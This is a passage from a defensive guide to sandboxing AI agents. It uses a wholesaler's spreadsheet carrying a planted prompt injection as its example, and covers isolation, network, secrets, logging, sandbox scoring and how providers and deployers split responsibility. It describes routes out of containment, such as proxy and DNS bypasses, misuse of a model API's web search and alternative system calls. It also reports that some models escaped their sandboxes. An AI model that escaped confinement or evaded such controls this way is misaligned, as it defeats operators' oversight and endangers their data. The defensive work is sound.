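| Credential for the cluster's control interface | Left out of sandboxes that come from a template; other pods normally receive it | Turn it off for any sandbox created without a template |
| Network | With a template, the public internet but no internal addresses; without one, no policy from Agent Sandbox | Allow only the addresses that the work needs |
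| Account and privileges | Whatever the image and pod settings specify | Use an ordinary account and remove special privileges |
| Memory and processor time | No limit from Agent Sandbox | Set limits for each container |
| Lifetime | No expiry | Set an end time, or delete the sandbox after the session |

The type of isolation is the easiest to overlook. The project's basic example creates an object called a Sandbox but doesn't specify gVisor or Kata, so on most clusters, anyone who copies it gets an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. A separate example from Kubernetes is a much better starting point for an agent because it specifies gVisor, leaves out the cluster credential and removes special privileges.

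*Sandbox Pod Runtimes*, documentation from the software vendor Solace, explains that if a pod names a type of isolation the cluster doesn't have, Kubernetes rejects the pod and the work doesn't start. Naming an unavailable type is therefore safer than naming none.

The cloud provider partly determines how easily an operator can get gVisor or Kata. Podala Narasimha finds that Google offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor and Microsoft's Azure offers Kata. An example from Kubernetes uses the Azure service to give each user's agent its own virtual machine. Amazon had no managed option when he wrote in October 2026, so its customers had to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves.

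When an administrator corrects a template, Agent Sandbox by default leaves the sandboxes already waiting in the pool unchanged, so the next few sessions may receive the old settings. The administrator can delete the waiting sandboxes or choose the option that replaces them whenever the template changes. Neither method replaces a sandbox that a session is already using. Changes to the template's network rules, however, apply to existing sandboxes too.

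The missing expiry date matters most when people share sandboxes. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that persists between users can carry contamination from one user to the next. If the wholesaler reused a sandbox after the supplier's spreadsheet had run its hidden command, a program left behind could read the next employee's files, and neither gVisor nor Kata would prevent it.

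## Controls on files, networks, secrets and resources

Code that never leaves its sandbox can still do harm with whatever the deployer makes available there, such as shared files, a network connection or a password. CoSAI reviewed cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents harmed real systems. In most of them, the agent used network access that someone had given it on purpose or left open by mistake.

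Podala Narasimha applies a rule that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta later published as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires a single session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with outside systems or change them. If any one of the three is missing, a successful injection does less damage. The wholesale company's agent has to read suppliers' files, so the company can't remove the untrusted input and has to restrict the other two.

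### Files

The deployer chooses which host folders appear in the sandbox and whether code may write to them. With a virtual machine, software on the host enforces this choice, so even an administrator account inside the virtual machine can't write to a folder shared as read-only. The supplier's spreadsheet should be read-only so that the company keeps an unaltered copy of what it received, and the agent's results should go to a separate folder.

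The usual gap is a writable folder whose contents another program later runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by its AI security testers in January 2026, gives examples from programmers' machines. A command line runs its start-up file every time it opens. Coding tools have hooks, which are commands that run on certain events, and a project's MCP settings may contain commands that start a tool. Many of these run outside the sandbox. Hostile code can therefore add commands to a settings file and exit normally, and those commands will run on the host the next time the programmer opens the project.

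NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the project folder and to the agent's configuration files, including any inside that folder. A person who wants to change a configuration file should have to edit it directly, not just approve the change in the coding tool.

Sandboxes often need to read a few of the user's settings to start. NVIDIA suggests allowing those reads during start-up and blocking them afterwards. CoSAI would also keep the Docker socket, a file through which programs send commands to Docker, out of the sandbox. Access to it amounts to administrator rights on the host, so a deployer who shares it lets code in the sandbox bypass the other file rules.

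### Network connections

Under default-deny egress control, the sandbox may contact only the addresses on an allowlist. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that tight egress rules made attacks slower and less reliable for the company's testers, who spent six months assessing a range of agents. The testers had to work through the agent itself instead of connecting directly to its machine. The agent sometimes began refusing requests, and they then had to restart the session.

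The protection an allowlist provides depends on how it is enforced. The *egress-gateway* in Apache Magpie, an open-source agent framework, is a proxy that rejects connections to hosts not on its allowlist. Tools find the proxy through an environment variable. A hostile program can ignore the variable and connect directly, so the proxy can contain it only if the host machine also blocks every route around the proxy.

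A simple network filter checks numeric addresses, which large services change often, so the lists for Maiti's healthcare agents needed regular updates. Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on host names instead, but programs can get around these too. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0002* acknowledges that its sandbox's proxy judges a connection by the server name that the program announces. Because many websites share a delivery network, a program can announce an approved site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. To prevent this, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic and check the request itself.

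Name lookups can also leak data. If a program looks up a name in an attacker's domain, the lookup service passes the query to the attacker's server, including any data the program wrote into the name. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers, but an ordinary trusted server still forwards queries for names it has no record of. The trusted server should therefore refuse any name that isn't on the allowlist.

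Cloud machines have a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. Programs can use it to get details of the machine and often temporary credentials to the company's cloud account. CoSAI recommends blocking it. A deployer can easily overlook it because it isn't on the public internet, so a rule about internet traffic may not cover it. One of Maiti's agents audits the security of the others, and its allowlist includes the metadata service and every machine in the fleet. It may need that access, but a prompt injection in this agent could do far more damage than one in his other agents.

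### Services on the allowlist

Each permitted service has its own flaws and features, and often its own internet connection. Suppose the wholesaler allows its agent to contact a package proxy, a server that downloads Python packages from the internet and keeps copies. The sandbox has no direct internet connection, but the proxy does, and anyone who takes control of the proxy can use that connection. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment this way in July 2026.

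A package proxy delivers other people's code even when the proxy itself is secure, and installing a package can run commands immediately. NVIDIA's testers found that asking a coding agent to install a malicious package remained an extremely effective attack, because the request looks routine. They recommend allowing packages only from repositories that the company has checked.

The risk grows with the length of the list. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each service has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that hostile code could exploit, and that the flaws are independent. With ten services, the chance of at least one such flaw is:

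1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

An agent can also reach outside the sandbox through a service that has no flaws. A runtime inside the sandbox has to contact the model, and CoSAI describes tests in which the model's interface was the only permitted connection. Some of the models used the interface's built-in web search and page retrieval, so the provider's servers contacted outside addresses on their behalf. An address filter couldn't have stopped this, because every connection from the sandbox went to a permitted address. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, addresses the problem by rerouting model calls to servers that the deployer controls. It is simpler to keep the runtime outside the sandbox, so that the code inside never needs to contact the model.

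A permitted service may also accept uploads to anyone's account. When hidden instructions led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files, the files went to an approved domain. Zuplo's *Anthropic made the case for MCP gateways*, a post by a gateway vendor, explains that Anthropic responded with a proxy inside the virtual machine, because that was the only place it could tell where a key had come from. A gateway outside the virtual machine can't tell this, but it can replace the key in each request with that of the company using the gateway, so that the upload doesn't go to the attacker's account. Hostile code also can't take over an outside gateway by taking over the virtual machine.

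### Secrets

Passing keys to a program through environment variables is reasonable if the company wrote all the code in the container, but unsafe if a stranger may have influenced that code. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

He moved the keys to a credential proxy in a separate container. When the agent calls a model, it sends the request to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks the request's destination and size and how often the agent is making requests. It then adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. Hostile code never receives the key, so it can't copy it, but it can still send requests through the proxy. If the key allows deleting a code repository, hostile code can delete the repository this way, so the key should have only the rights that the task requires.

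Maiti's arrangement has another gap, because the proxy appears to share a pod with the agent and Kubernetes applies network rules to whole pods. The agent's code can therefore contact any address the proxy is allowed to contact, so it could bypass the proxy and use a key supplied by an attacker. If the proxy ran in its own pod, the deployer could allow only the proxy to contact outside services.

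CoSAI recommends giving each task short-lived credentials that are revoked automatically when the task ends, partly because a permanent database password and a reusable network key made the Hugging Face breach worse. The service that accepts the credential enforces the expiry, so the expiry works even if the sandbox has failed. Short-lived credentials don't help much against code that acts immediately, since a program may need only a minute to copy a customer list.

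An agent can also leak secrets in its replies. In NVIDIA's tests, egress rules stopped the testers from sending credentials directly over the network. But the model could still read the credentials, and the testers used several messages to get it to reveal them in the chat.

### Resource limits and disposable sessions

A hostile or faulty program can disrupt a machine by using up its memory, filling its disk or starting endless copies of itself. The host should enforce limits on memory, disk space and the number of processes, because code with administrator rights inside the sandbox can change any limits set there. Podala Narasimha's example allows a sandbox one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space.

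These limits don't cover resources outside the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes sponge attacks, which deliberately use up computing power, memory or calls to other services. A program can stay within its memory limit and still print so much text that the company pays heavily for the model to read it. The runtime therefore has to limit both the length of the output and the number of runs.

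Long-lived sandboxes accumulate credentials, packages and files from earlier projects, which make a break-in more valuable to an attacker. NVIDIA suggests creating a sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, such as weekly. The wholesaler should create one for each question, because with a weekly rebuild employees would share a sandbox for days. Deleting a sandbox does not remove anything its code wrote to a shared folder, including commands in a settings file.

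### Logs and alerts

The runtime should send its records to a separate machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

The company still has to trust whoever runs the log server. CoSAI therefore recommends tamper-evident logs, in which an outsider can detect changes. One method is a hash chain. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short value that is practically certain to change if the text changes. For each new entry eₙ, the logger calculates

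hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

so that each value depends on all the earlier entries. If someone alters entry 40, its value and all the later ones will no longer match. A person who controls the server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company has to send the latest value to an outside party at intervals. If it does this every hour, an intruder could alter entries from the past hour without detection, but not older ones.

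Sandbox logs may also contain text written by an attacker. Podala Narasimha warns that a line in a log can carry instructions to an agent that reads it. An agent that reviews these logs should therefore not be able to change anything.

Logs aren't much use if nobody reads them in time. CoSAI recounts that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its container after a simulated user asked it to. The researcher learned of the escape when the model emailed him while he was in a park. Later, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found incidents that neither it nor the affected organisations had noticed.

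CoSAI recommends alerts for blocked connections and lookups, refused system calls, and attempts to use the metadata service or the Docker socket. Several of these in a row would be strange during a price comparison, so the runtime could suspend the session before anyone reads the alerts. The alerts won't catch code that misuses a permitted service, because the controls allow its requests.

### Testing the sandbox

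A deployer may write a correct rule that never takes effect, for instance because the network software doesn't support it. CoSAI recommends an automatic test before each run, which can catch this. It says the test should try outside connections, forbidden files and the alternative system call numbers that some models used to get past a filter.

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to scoring sandboxes, includes a test program called ast-probe. It checks whether it can open protected files for writing but closes them without changing anything, so it should be safe on live systems. It can't detect logging on the host, and it wrongly reports some virtual machines as ordinary processes with no isolation.

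Such tests cover only the routes someone has thought of. A package proxy that refuses a forbidden address will pass, even if it has an undiscovered flaw.

### A policy for the spreadsheet agent

The wholesaler's agent needs no internet access or secrets to answer questions about a supplier's spreadsheet. In the illustrative values below, the processor, memory and disk limits match Podala Narasimha's example, and the rest are invented.

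| Control | Illustrative value | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A new microVM for each question, with an ordinary account inside | Host |
| Input | Only the uploaded spreadsheet, read-only, up to 50 MB | Host |
| System files | Read-only, with Python and libraries for tables and charts already installed | Host |
| Working folder | Writable, up to 512 MiB | Host |
| Network | No network device; code and output travel over a direct channel between the host and the microVM | Host |
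| Secrets | None in the microVM; the runtime keeps the model key | Runtime |
| Processor and memory | One processor and 1 GiB | Host |
| Time | 60 seconds per run and 30 runs per question, then deletion of the microVM | Runtime and host |
| Printed output | 20,000 characters per run | Runtime |
| Result files | Tables and images up to 10 MB, with table cells saved as plain values and not formulas | Runtime |
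| Answers | Plain text, with no clickable links or outside images | Chat page |
| Other tools | None, so the agent can't send email or change records | Runtime |
| Logs | Every program, its output and every reported refusal, on a server that only accepts additions; hourly copies of the latest hash go to an outside party | Runtime and log server |
| Alerts | Three refused requests suspend the session and notify security staff within five minutes | Runtime |
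| Tests | Connecting to an outside address, changing the spreadsheet and using 2 GiB of memory must all fail before the first run | Runtime |

### What a hostile script could still do

Suppose the hidden sentence in row 14 leads the model to write a hostile program, and every control works. The program can read the whole spreadsheet, but the supplier already has that information. It finds no keys, no other company files and no network device.

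The microVM has no network device, so if code inside it tries to connect to the internet, the attempt fails where the host can't see it. An alert about the attempt therefore needs a monitor inside the microVM, and code that takes over the guest kernel could silence that monitor. The company could instead provide a network device and have the host block and record all its traffic. That would produce more reliable alerts, but safety would depend on a filter. This agent never needs a network, so leaving out the device is the better choice.

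The program can also falsify the answer, for example by leaving the supplier's largest price rise out of the comparison. None of the controls would detect this. The supplier could have put false prices in the spreadsheet anyway, so the employee should check important figures against the company's invoices.

The program's output might also contain more instructions for the model. Because the agent has no other tools, the model can follow them only by writing more code for the same microVM or by giving a misleading answer. That answer might ask the employee to send the supplier last month's price list, which she can do because she has the email access and company files that the program lacks.

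The risk increases if she uploads a rival supplier's spreadsheet to compare the two, because the program can then read both. If she also asks for a draft email to the first supplier, the program could insert the rival's prices. The company can keep the program from reading both files by processing each in its own microVM and combining only the numbers needed for the comparison.

The program can waste money as well. At 60 seconds a run, 30 runs use half an hour of processor time. The cost of the model may matter more. If 20,000 characters are about 5,000 tokens, and the runtime sends the growing conversation back to the model after every run, the outputs alone add up to:

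5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 5,000 × 465 = 2.3 million tokens

Cutting the output limit to 4,000 characters would reduce this to about 465,000 tokens. The model would also be more likely to print totals instead of long lists, though it might then need more runs.

Files the program leaves in the working folder may affect later runs for the same question, but the host deletes them when it deletes the microVM. The program could reach the host only by exploiting a flaw in the isolation boundary.

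### Scoring the policy

The developer georgebuilds complains in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that "sandboxed" can mean anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. The open scheme, first published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores how hard each is to bypass.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Full network access |
| 1 | The code can ignore or avoid the control | A proxy that programs find through an environment variable |
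| 2 | Separate software enforces the control, and an operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock |
| 4 | Hardware enforces the control, or the protected thing isn't in the sandbox | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

The taxonomy also scores how finely each control can distinguish between requests. This granularity score runs from 0 to 3, and a simple on-off switch gets 1. On strength, the spreadsheet policy would score as follows if the company built it as written:

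| Layer | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | A microVM |
| Resource limits | 4 | The host fixes the microVM's size |
| Files | 4 | A fresh system with only the spreadsheet attached |
| Network | 4 | No network device |
| Secrets | 4 | None in the microVM |
| Control of actions | Not addressed | No rules on what code may do with its access |
| Logging | 3 | A tamper-evident log |

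The scoring guide converts these scores into ratings for seven threats. It counts data theft as addressed if the scores for files, network and secrets are all at least 2. Under the guide, the policy addresses data theft, compromised packages, movement to other systems, escape and resource exhaustion. It only partly addresses destructive operations and persistence, because addressing those also requires control of actions.

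Some of these ratings are misleading. The policy loses marks for destructive operations on remote systems, even though the microVM has no network connection. The rating for data theft doesn't account for the risk that the employee might email a rival's prices to a supplier. That rating also depends on how the company does the scoring. If the sandbox contains no secrets, ast-probe can't assess that layer, and data theft falls to "partly addressed". A sandbox that holds secrets behind a credential proxy could therefore score higher than one that needs no secrets.

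The thresholds also hide large differences. If the company replaced the missing network device with a filtering proxy that scored 2, all seven ratings would stay the same. OpenAI's network boundary failed in the July incident, and TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, estimates that it scored 2. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the threat ratings.

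Georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. E2B scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for secrets, so it could be combined with a product that scores higher for secrets. The combined score can be too high when one product weakens another. If the wholesaler added a credential proxy that the microVM reached over a network, the combined network score would stay at 4 even though the microVM would no longer be cut off from the network.

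TechRadar adds that the taxonomy doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person or what happens after containment fails, and that nearly all the published product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist for finding missing controls. According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with open network access and readable credentials, and the scores would immediately show that problem.

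### CoSAI's recommendations and other guidance

CoSAI, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, and NVIDIA agree that one barrier isn't enough, but they emphasise different controls.

| Subject | CoSAI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Operating system limits as a baseline, with gVisor or microVMs where the work needs more | Separate domains for high-risk agents | Operating system limits mandatory, virtualisation recommended |
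| Files | Limits that the operating system enforces, and no Docker socket | No write access to logs | No writes outside the workspace or to configuration files |
| Network | Treat every permitted service, including the model's interface, as a possible way out | Human approval for outgoing connections where an error would be costly | Deny by default, with a short allowlist |
| Secrets | A credential proxy and short-lived credentials for each task | A separate identity for each agent, with minimal rights | A secrets manager and short-lived tokens |
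| Testing | Automatic checks before any run | Regular penetration tests | Regular checks that the sandbox works as expected |

CoSAI's list is the strongest on detecting failure and on the services a sandbox depends on. It also recommends that a sub-agent never have more authority than the agent that created it. For software in the isolation path, it recommends having no known exploitable flaws, measuring how long fixes take to install, and naming a substitute control for any flaw that can't be fixed quickly. But the list sets no limits on processor time, memory or disk, so if a deployer followed only CoSAI, a runaway program could still make a server unusable.

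The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CoSAI sets no such limit. If the wholesaler considers its suppliers' prices sensitive, the agencies' advice would rule out the spreadsheet agent, however good its sandbox was. This advice is cautious, but it reduces what an attacker can gain when the sandbox has an undiscovered flaw.

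The agencies and NVIDIA also differ on using models as safeguards. The agencies recommend prompt injection filters and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. NVIDIA reports that its testers routinely defeated such defences, and it puts access control first, so that only authorised people can use the agent. The two positions are compatible if the second agent is an extra check and containment doesn't depend on it. Access control wouldn't have stopped the supplier, though, because an authorised employee uploaded the spreadsheet.

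NVIDIA recommends letting the agent work freely in its own folder, blocking access to the most sensitive files even with the user's approval, and requiring new approval each time for anything in between. This fits the agencies' advice to reserve approval for actions where a mistake would be serious.

Some of these controls are still only planned, even at the companies that build the most capable models. CoSAI notes that Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in July 2026, includes a security goal of limiting internet connections to an allowlist.

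## How providers and deployers divide the work

A deployer who rents a sandbox gets some of these controls from the provider and has to set up the others. Cloud companies call this split shared responsibility. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the usual definition. AWS is responsible for securing the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services (security "of" the cloud), and the customer is responsible for securing its own data, applications and settings (security "in" the cloud).

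The division of work depends on the service. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine from AWS has to patch its operating system and configure its firewall, while one who rents only file storage leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who may read the files. Shared responsibility usually means that each party does a separate part of the job. Both have to patch software, for example, but each in its own layer.

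### Three meanings of "responsible"

A party can be responsible for a harm because it could have prevented it, because it promised in a contract or its documentation to prevent it, or because the law makes it pay. These are often different parties. Suppose the wholesale company rents a sandbox, and a flaw in the provider's hypervisor lets another customer's code read the wholesaler's price lists. Only the provider could have fixed the flaw, and its documentation probably promised isolation, but the contract may limit what it owes the wholesaler to a year's fees.

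A provider may also assign its customers a task that no customer can do reliably. For example, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, a guide to its service for running agents, makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. When a provider's documentation assigns a task to the customer, the deployer can safely conclude only that the provider hasn't promised to do it.

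### Alibaba Cloud's FC Agent Sandbox

Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Responsibility*, written for its FC Agent Sandbox service, lists five duties for the platform and seven for the user.

The platform must manage each sandbox from creation to deletion, including reclaiming it when its time runs out. It must also provide isolation and resource boundaries, though Alibaba claims only that these reduce the risk of interference between users. Finally, it must authenticate access to the control plane, the interface through which customers create and manage sandboxes. Authentication keeps out people without valid credentials, but someone who has stolen a customer's key can still get in if the key has the necessary rights.

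The remaining two platform duties are vaguer. Alibaba provides "baseline security mechanisms" for keys, templates, files, commands and addresses, but does not specify the mechanisms or their default settings. It also protects its servers and operations according to its own product security requirements, but gives no deadline for fixing a flaw.

The user's duties are more specific. Applied to the spreadsheet agent, they would mean roughly the following:

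| What Alibaba asks of the user | What the wholesaler would do |
|---|---|
| Manage keys, identities and tokens | Keep the key that creates sandboxes in the runtime, with no other rights |
| Decide which code may run, and validate inputs, generated code, files and dependencies | Allow Python for table work, and assume that some hostile code will pass any check |
| Control which files, environment variables, networks, cloud resources and ports the sandbox can use | Provide the one spreadsheet and nothing else |
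| Set time limits, output limits and cleanup | Stop each run after 60 seconds and delete the sandbox after each question |
| Filter sensitive information out of results and error messages | Have little to filter, because the sandbox holds no secrets |
| Separate storage and credentials by customer, task and type of data | Keep each supplier's files in a separate place |
| Protect any service that the sandbox exposes to the internet | Expose none |

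Validating code is the duty the wholesaler is least able to carry out, because a determined attacker can get past any check. The wholesaler would do better to put most of its effort into limiting what the sandbox can reach.

Alibaba supplies the mechanism that reclaims a sandbox when its time limit expires, but the user has to choose the limit. Alibaba can't choose it well, because a two-hour run might be a runaway program for one customer and a normal job for another.

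Alibaba then lists eight "shared risks": leaked credentials, access to other people's data, command injection, network abuse, exhausted resources, compromised packages, exposed services and leaks through logs. It doesn't divide these risks between the parties, but all eight items in the minimum security baseline that follows are instructions to the user. The list leaves out escape from the sandbox, which is reasonable because only the platform can prevent it. But Alibaba also doesn't mention telling customers if an escape happens, so a deployer should ask about that before signing.

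### Two other sandbox services and a framework

Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* divides the work similarly. Cloudflare isolates each sandbox from other sandboxes and from the customer's own program. The customer has to give each user or job a separate sandbox, keep credentials out of it, and check whatever it returns. Cloudflare treats the sandbox as the smallest unit of trust because every process inside one effectively has administrator rights and can read the other processes' files.

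Modal, which rents out computing power for AI work, isolates untrusted code, and customers have to add network restrictions, resource limits and timeouts. Modal is more precise than Alibaba about its own work, and commits to fixing critical flaws in its systems within 24 hours, high-severity ones within a week and medium ones within a month. These periods start when a fix becomes available, so a flaw with no available fix has no deadline.

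The two companies differ most in their default settings. A Cloudflare container starts without internet access. According to Modal's *Networking and security*, a Modal sandbox refuses incoming connections but can contact any public address. Both companies leave the network policy to the customer. If the customer sets none, a hostile program could send the wholesaler's spreadsheet out of a Modal sandbox but not out of a Cloudflare container. Cloudflare also offers the Dynamic Worker, a sandbox with the same network access as the customer's own program unless the customer turns that access off.

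Framework authors tend to take on much less of the containment work. Langflow's *Security* describes Langflow, an open-source framework for building agents, as a code execution platform. Its code editor gives developers full access to the server's process, files and network. Its access controls are meant for convenience, not security, and Langflow doesn't isolate users who share a process, so the deployer has to supply the isolation.

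Langflow sets out how much isolation different deployers need. A developer working locally should consider a container for untrusted or generated code. A company that serves its own agents to customers has to add authentication, separate users' data and sanitize inputs and outputs. Anyone who offers Langflow itself to outsiders must assume that all code may be malicious, and must separate customers' processes, disks, networks and databases. These requirements are clear enough for a deployer to know what to buy or build. Langflow's maintainers still have to fix defects in their own code, and they publish security advisories for them.

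### A fully managed agent service

In a fully managed service, one company runs the agent's loop, the sandbox and the machines. AWS offers such a service, called the managed harness, as part of AgentCore. Under AWS's *Security and access controls*, AWS is responsible for the runtime's code, the microVMs and their kernels.

Normally only the model can request a tool, but AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user submit a tool request directly, and the service would run the tool without involving the model. AWS began rejecting such requests on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw affected the service until 31 July 2026, and AWS published the bulletin on 4 August.

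Customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore don't get this protection. AWS tells them to make the same check themselves before passing input to their framework. Whether AWS or the customer is responsible for the check therefore depends on which product the customer uses, even though both products run on AWS's machines.

The customer keeps several duties in the managed service too. AWS checks the structure of a request but not the meaning of the prompt. It also trusts skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the customer attaches to an agent. Sessions run on the public network unless the customer changes the setting. AWS doesn't check which user a session belongs to, so if the wholesaler's application mixed up two session numbers, one employee could end up in another's session.

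AWS warns that any code in an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials of the role that the customer has given the agent. If that role can read every file in the wholesaler's account, the program that row 14 prompted can read them too, even when the microVM works as AWS promised.

A managed service can also include software that the customer installs. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) describes a flaw in a client library for AgentCore that let a logged-in user run commands in the sandbox by supplying a specially written package name. The flaw affected library versions below 1.18.1. AWS can publish a corrected library, but the old copy stays in the customer's application until the customer replaces it.

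Some managed services have the customer run the sandbox. Anthropic's *Security model* covers customers who use Managed Agents with their own sandboxes. Anthropic secures the control plane and isolates customers from one another there, while the customer must secure the sandbox image, network rules, keys and logs. Unusually, Anthropic also lists what it cannot do, such as know that a customer's key has leaked, detect a tampered image or separate tools from one another inside the sandbox. This is more helpful than a list of duties alone because customers can see which failures nobody else will notice.

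### A framework on the company's own cluster

If the wholesaler ran Langflow on its own Kubernetes cluster, it would be the sandbox provider as well as the deployer. It would have to patch the host kernels, install gVisor or Kata, and write and test the network rules, with no outside company watching for escapes.

Buying the software from a vendor moves some of this work back to the vendor. Cloudera, a data software company, supplies Agent Studio, which runs inside its AI platform. By default, Agent Studio requires users to log in, gives them only the permissions that someone has explicitly granted, and isolates their tool code. The customer still operates the software but doesn't have to discover that these controls are necessary. E2B offers a similar compromise for sandboxes, letting large customers run the part that executes code in their own cloud accounts.

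Teams within a company may also leave work undone because each assumes the other has done it. For example, the team that runs the cluster may assume the agent's developers chose gVisor, while the developers assume the cluster uses it by default. AWS can publish a list of who does what because it deals with thousands of customers in the same way, but a company with its own cluster has to write that list itself.

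### A coding agent on a laptop

A developer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop probably has less time for security than a cloud provider or a company's cluster team, and the laptop may hold passwords for all the systems she works on. In this case, Red Hat recommends putting the whole agent, including its runtime, in a sandbox so that the agent has no access to the host's credentials.

She can get most of the isolation from a vendor. Docker's *Security model* describes local sandboxes that run the agent in a microVM. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM but can reach only what the developer shares from the laptop. The current folder is shared by default, so if she starts the sandbox from her home folder, she may share far more than she meant to.

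Docker also chooses which internet addresses the sandbox can contact by default. The list includes broad wildcards, one of which covers many Google services unrelated to AI. Docker advises users to review the list and remove what they don't need, but few developers are likely to do this before starting work, so most laptops will keep Docker's defaults.

An employer can take over part of the user's containment work by choosing the coding tool, locking its settings and keeping production passwords off laptops. A freelancer has no employer to do this, so the vendor's defaults matter more for her than anything in its documentation about the user's responsibilities.

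### Duties that nobody picks up

The table below assigns each control to the parties that can carry it out. In the managed service, AWS is both the framework author and the sandbox provider. On its own cluster, the company is both the sandbox provider and the deployer. On the laptop, a vendor usually supplies the sandbox software and the developer runs it.

| Control | Framework author | Sandbox provider | Deployer | Easily left to nobody? |
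|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | Sends code only to the sandbox | Builds and patches it | Chooses a suitable type | No |
| Default settings | Ships safe ones | Ships safe ones | Reviews and tightens them | Yes |
| Sandbox images | Releases fixes for its own packages | Patches the images it supplies | Rebuilds its own images | Yes |
| Client libraries | Releases fixes | Releases fixes | Installs them | Yes |
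| Network access | Works without open access | Enforces the rules | Writes the allowlist | Yes, if the default is open |
| Secrets | Keeps them away from generated code | Offers safe storage or a proxy | Limits, replaces and revokes them | Yes, for revoking leaked keys |
| Time and resource limits | Limits runs and printed output | Enforces the limits | Chooses the values | No |
| Separation of users | Passes on the user's identity | Separates the sandboxes | Matches each user to a sandbox | Yes |
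| Approvals | Builds the mechanism | Blocks ways around it | Decides what needs approval | No |
| Logs and alerts | Records tool calls | Records activity on the platform | Reads the logs and responds | Yes |

Default settings are easy to neglect because the provider can say that configuration is the customer's job, while the customer assumes that a security product starts out secure. AWS warns that the access policies its command-line tool generates are for development and testing, and are too broad for production. A developer who gets an agent working with such a policy has no immediate reason to change it. The provider is best placed to fix this because changing a default protects every customer who never opens the settings page. Some customers will complain when a stricter default cuts off a tool's internet access, but they will at least know about the restriction.

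Sandbox images go out of date without anyone noticing. Modal patches its platform but leaves customers to patch their own images. AWS always patches the kernel, but it patches the language runtime only for customers who upload code without a container, and only until support for that version ends. Deleting the sandbox after each question doesn't help, because the next sandbox starts from the same outdated image.

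Alibaba asks users to pin the versions of their templates and packages, and also to patch them regularly. Pinning blocks tampered new releases, but it also blocks security fixes until someone changes the pinned version. The wholesaler therefore needs a named person to rebuild and test the image, perhaps once a month and immediately after a serious flaw becomes public.

Machines produce logs automatically, but someone has to review them. AgentCore sends each command that a customer runs through its command interface to the customer's log store, and AWS leaves it to the customer to set alarms and review the records. With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic can't see what the customer's software does with a session's content. Customers also have to review logs before they are deleted. Modal keeps sandbox logs for one day on its cheapest plan and for 30 days on its Team plan. With one-day retention,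 the record of an attack on Friday night would be gone before the wholesaler's staff returned on Monday.

### What the contracts promise

Documentation describes how a service works, but the contract determines what the customer can claim if it doesn't. E2B's documentation promises every session a hardware-isolated Firecracker microVM. Under E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024), however, the company supplies the service "as is" and without warranties. The published terms of three providers compare as follows:

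| Subject | Modal, May 2026 | Daytona, August 2025 | E2B, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | It will work largely as documented, for paying customers | "As is", with no warranty that it is secure | "As is", with no warranties |
| Most the provider will pay | Fees for the previous 12 months | The same, or $100 if that is more | Fees for the previous 12 months, or $1,000 if the customer paid none |
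| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Those about its data that involve intellectual property or breaches of law | Those arising from its use of the service | The same, unless E2B's negligence was the only cause |

Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) makes the most generous promise about performance, but if Modal breaches it, the only remedy is for Modal to correct the fault. The agreement also excludes Modal's open-source client tools. Daytona's *Terms of Service* (2025) offer little beyond "commercially reasonable" protection of customers' content.

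Suppose the wholesaler pays $200 a month for a year and then loses $150,000 because of a flaw in the provider's isolation boundary. Under any of the three contracts, the most it could recover is:

12 × $200 = $2,400, or 1.6% of its loss

The wholesaler might recover less, since all three providers also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Some countries restrict such exclusions, as E2B acknowledges, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. For most customers, though, the sandbox provider has accepted almost none of the financial risk of an escape, even if it is fully able to prevent one and has described its isolation in detail. The wholesaler should therefore choose a provider for its engineering and buy insurance separately.

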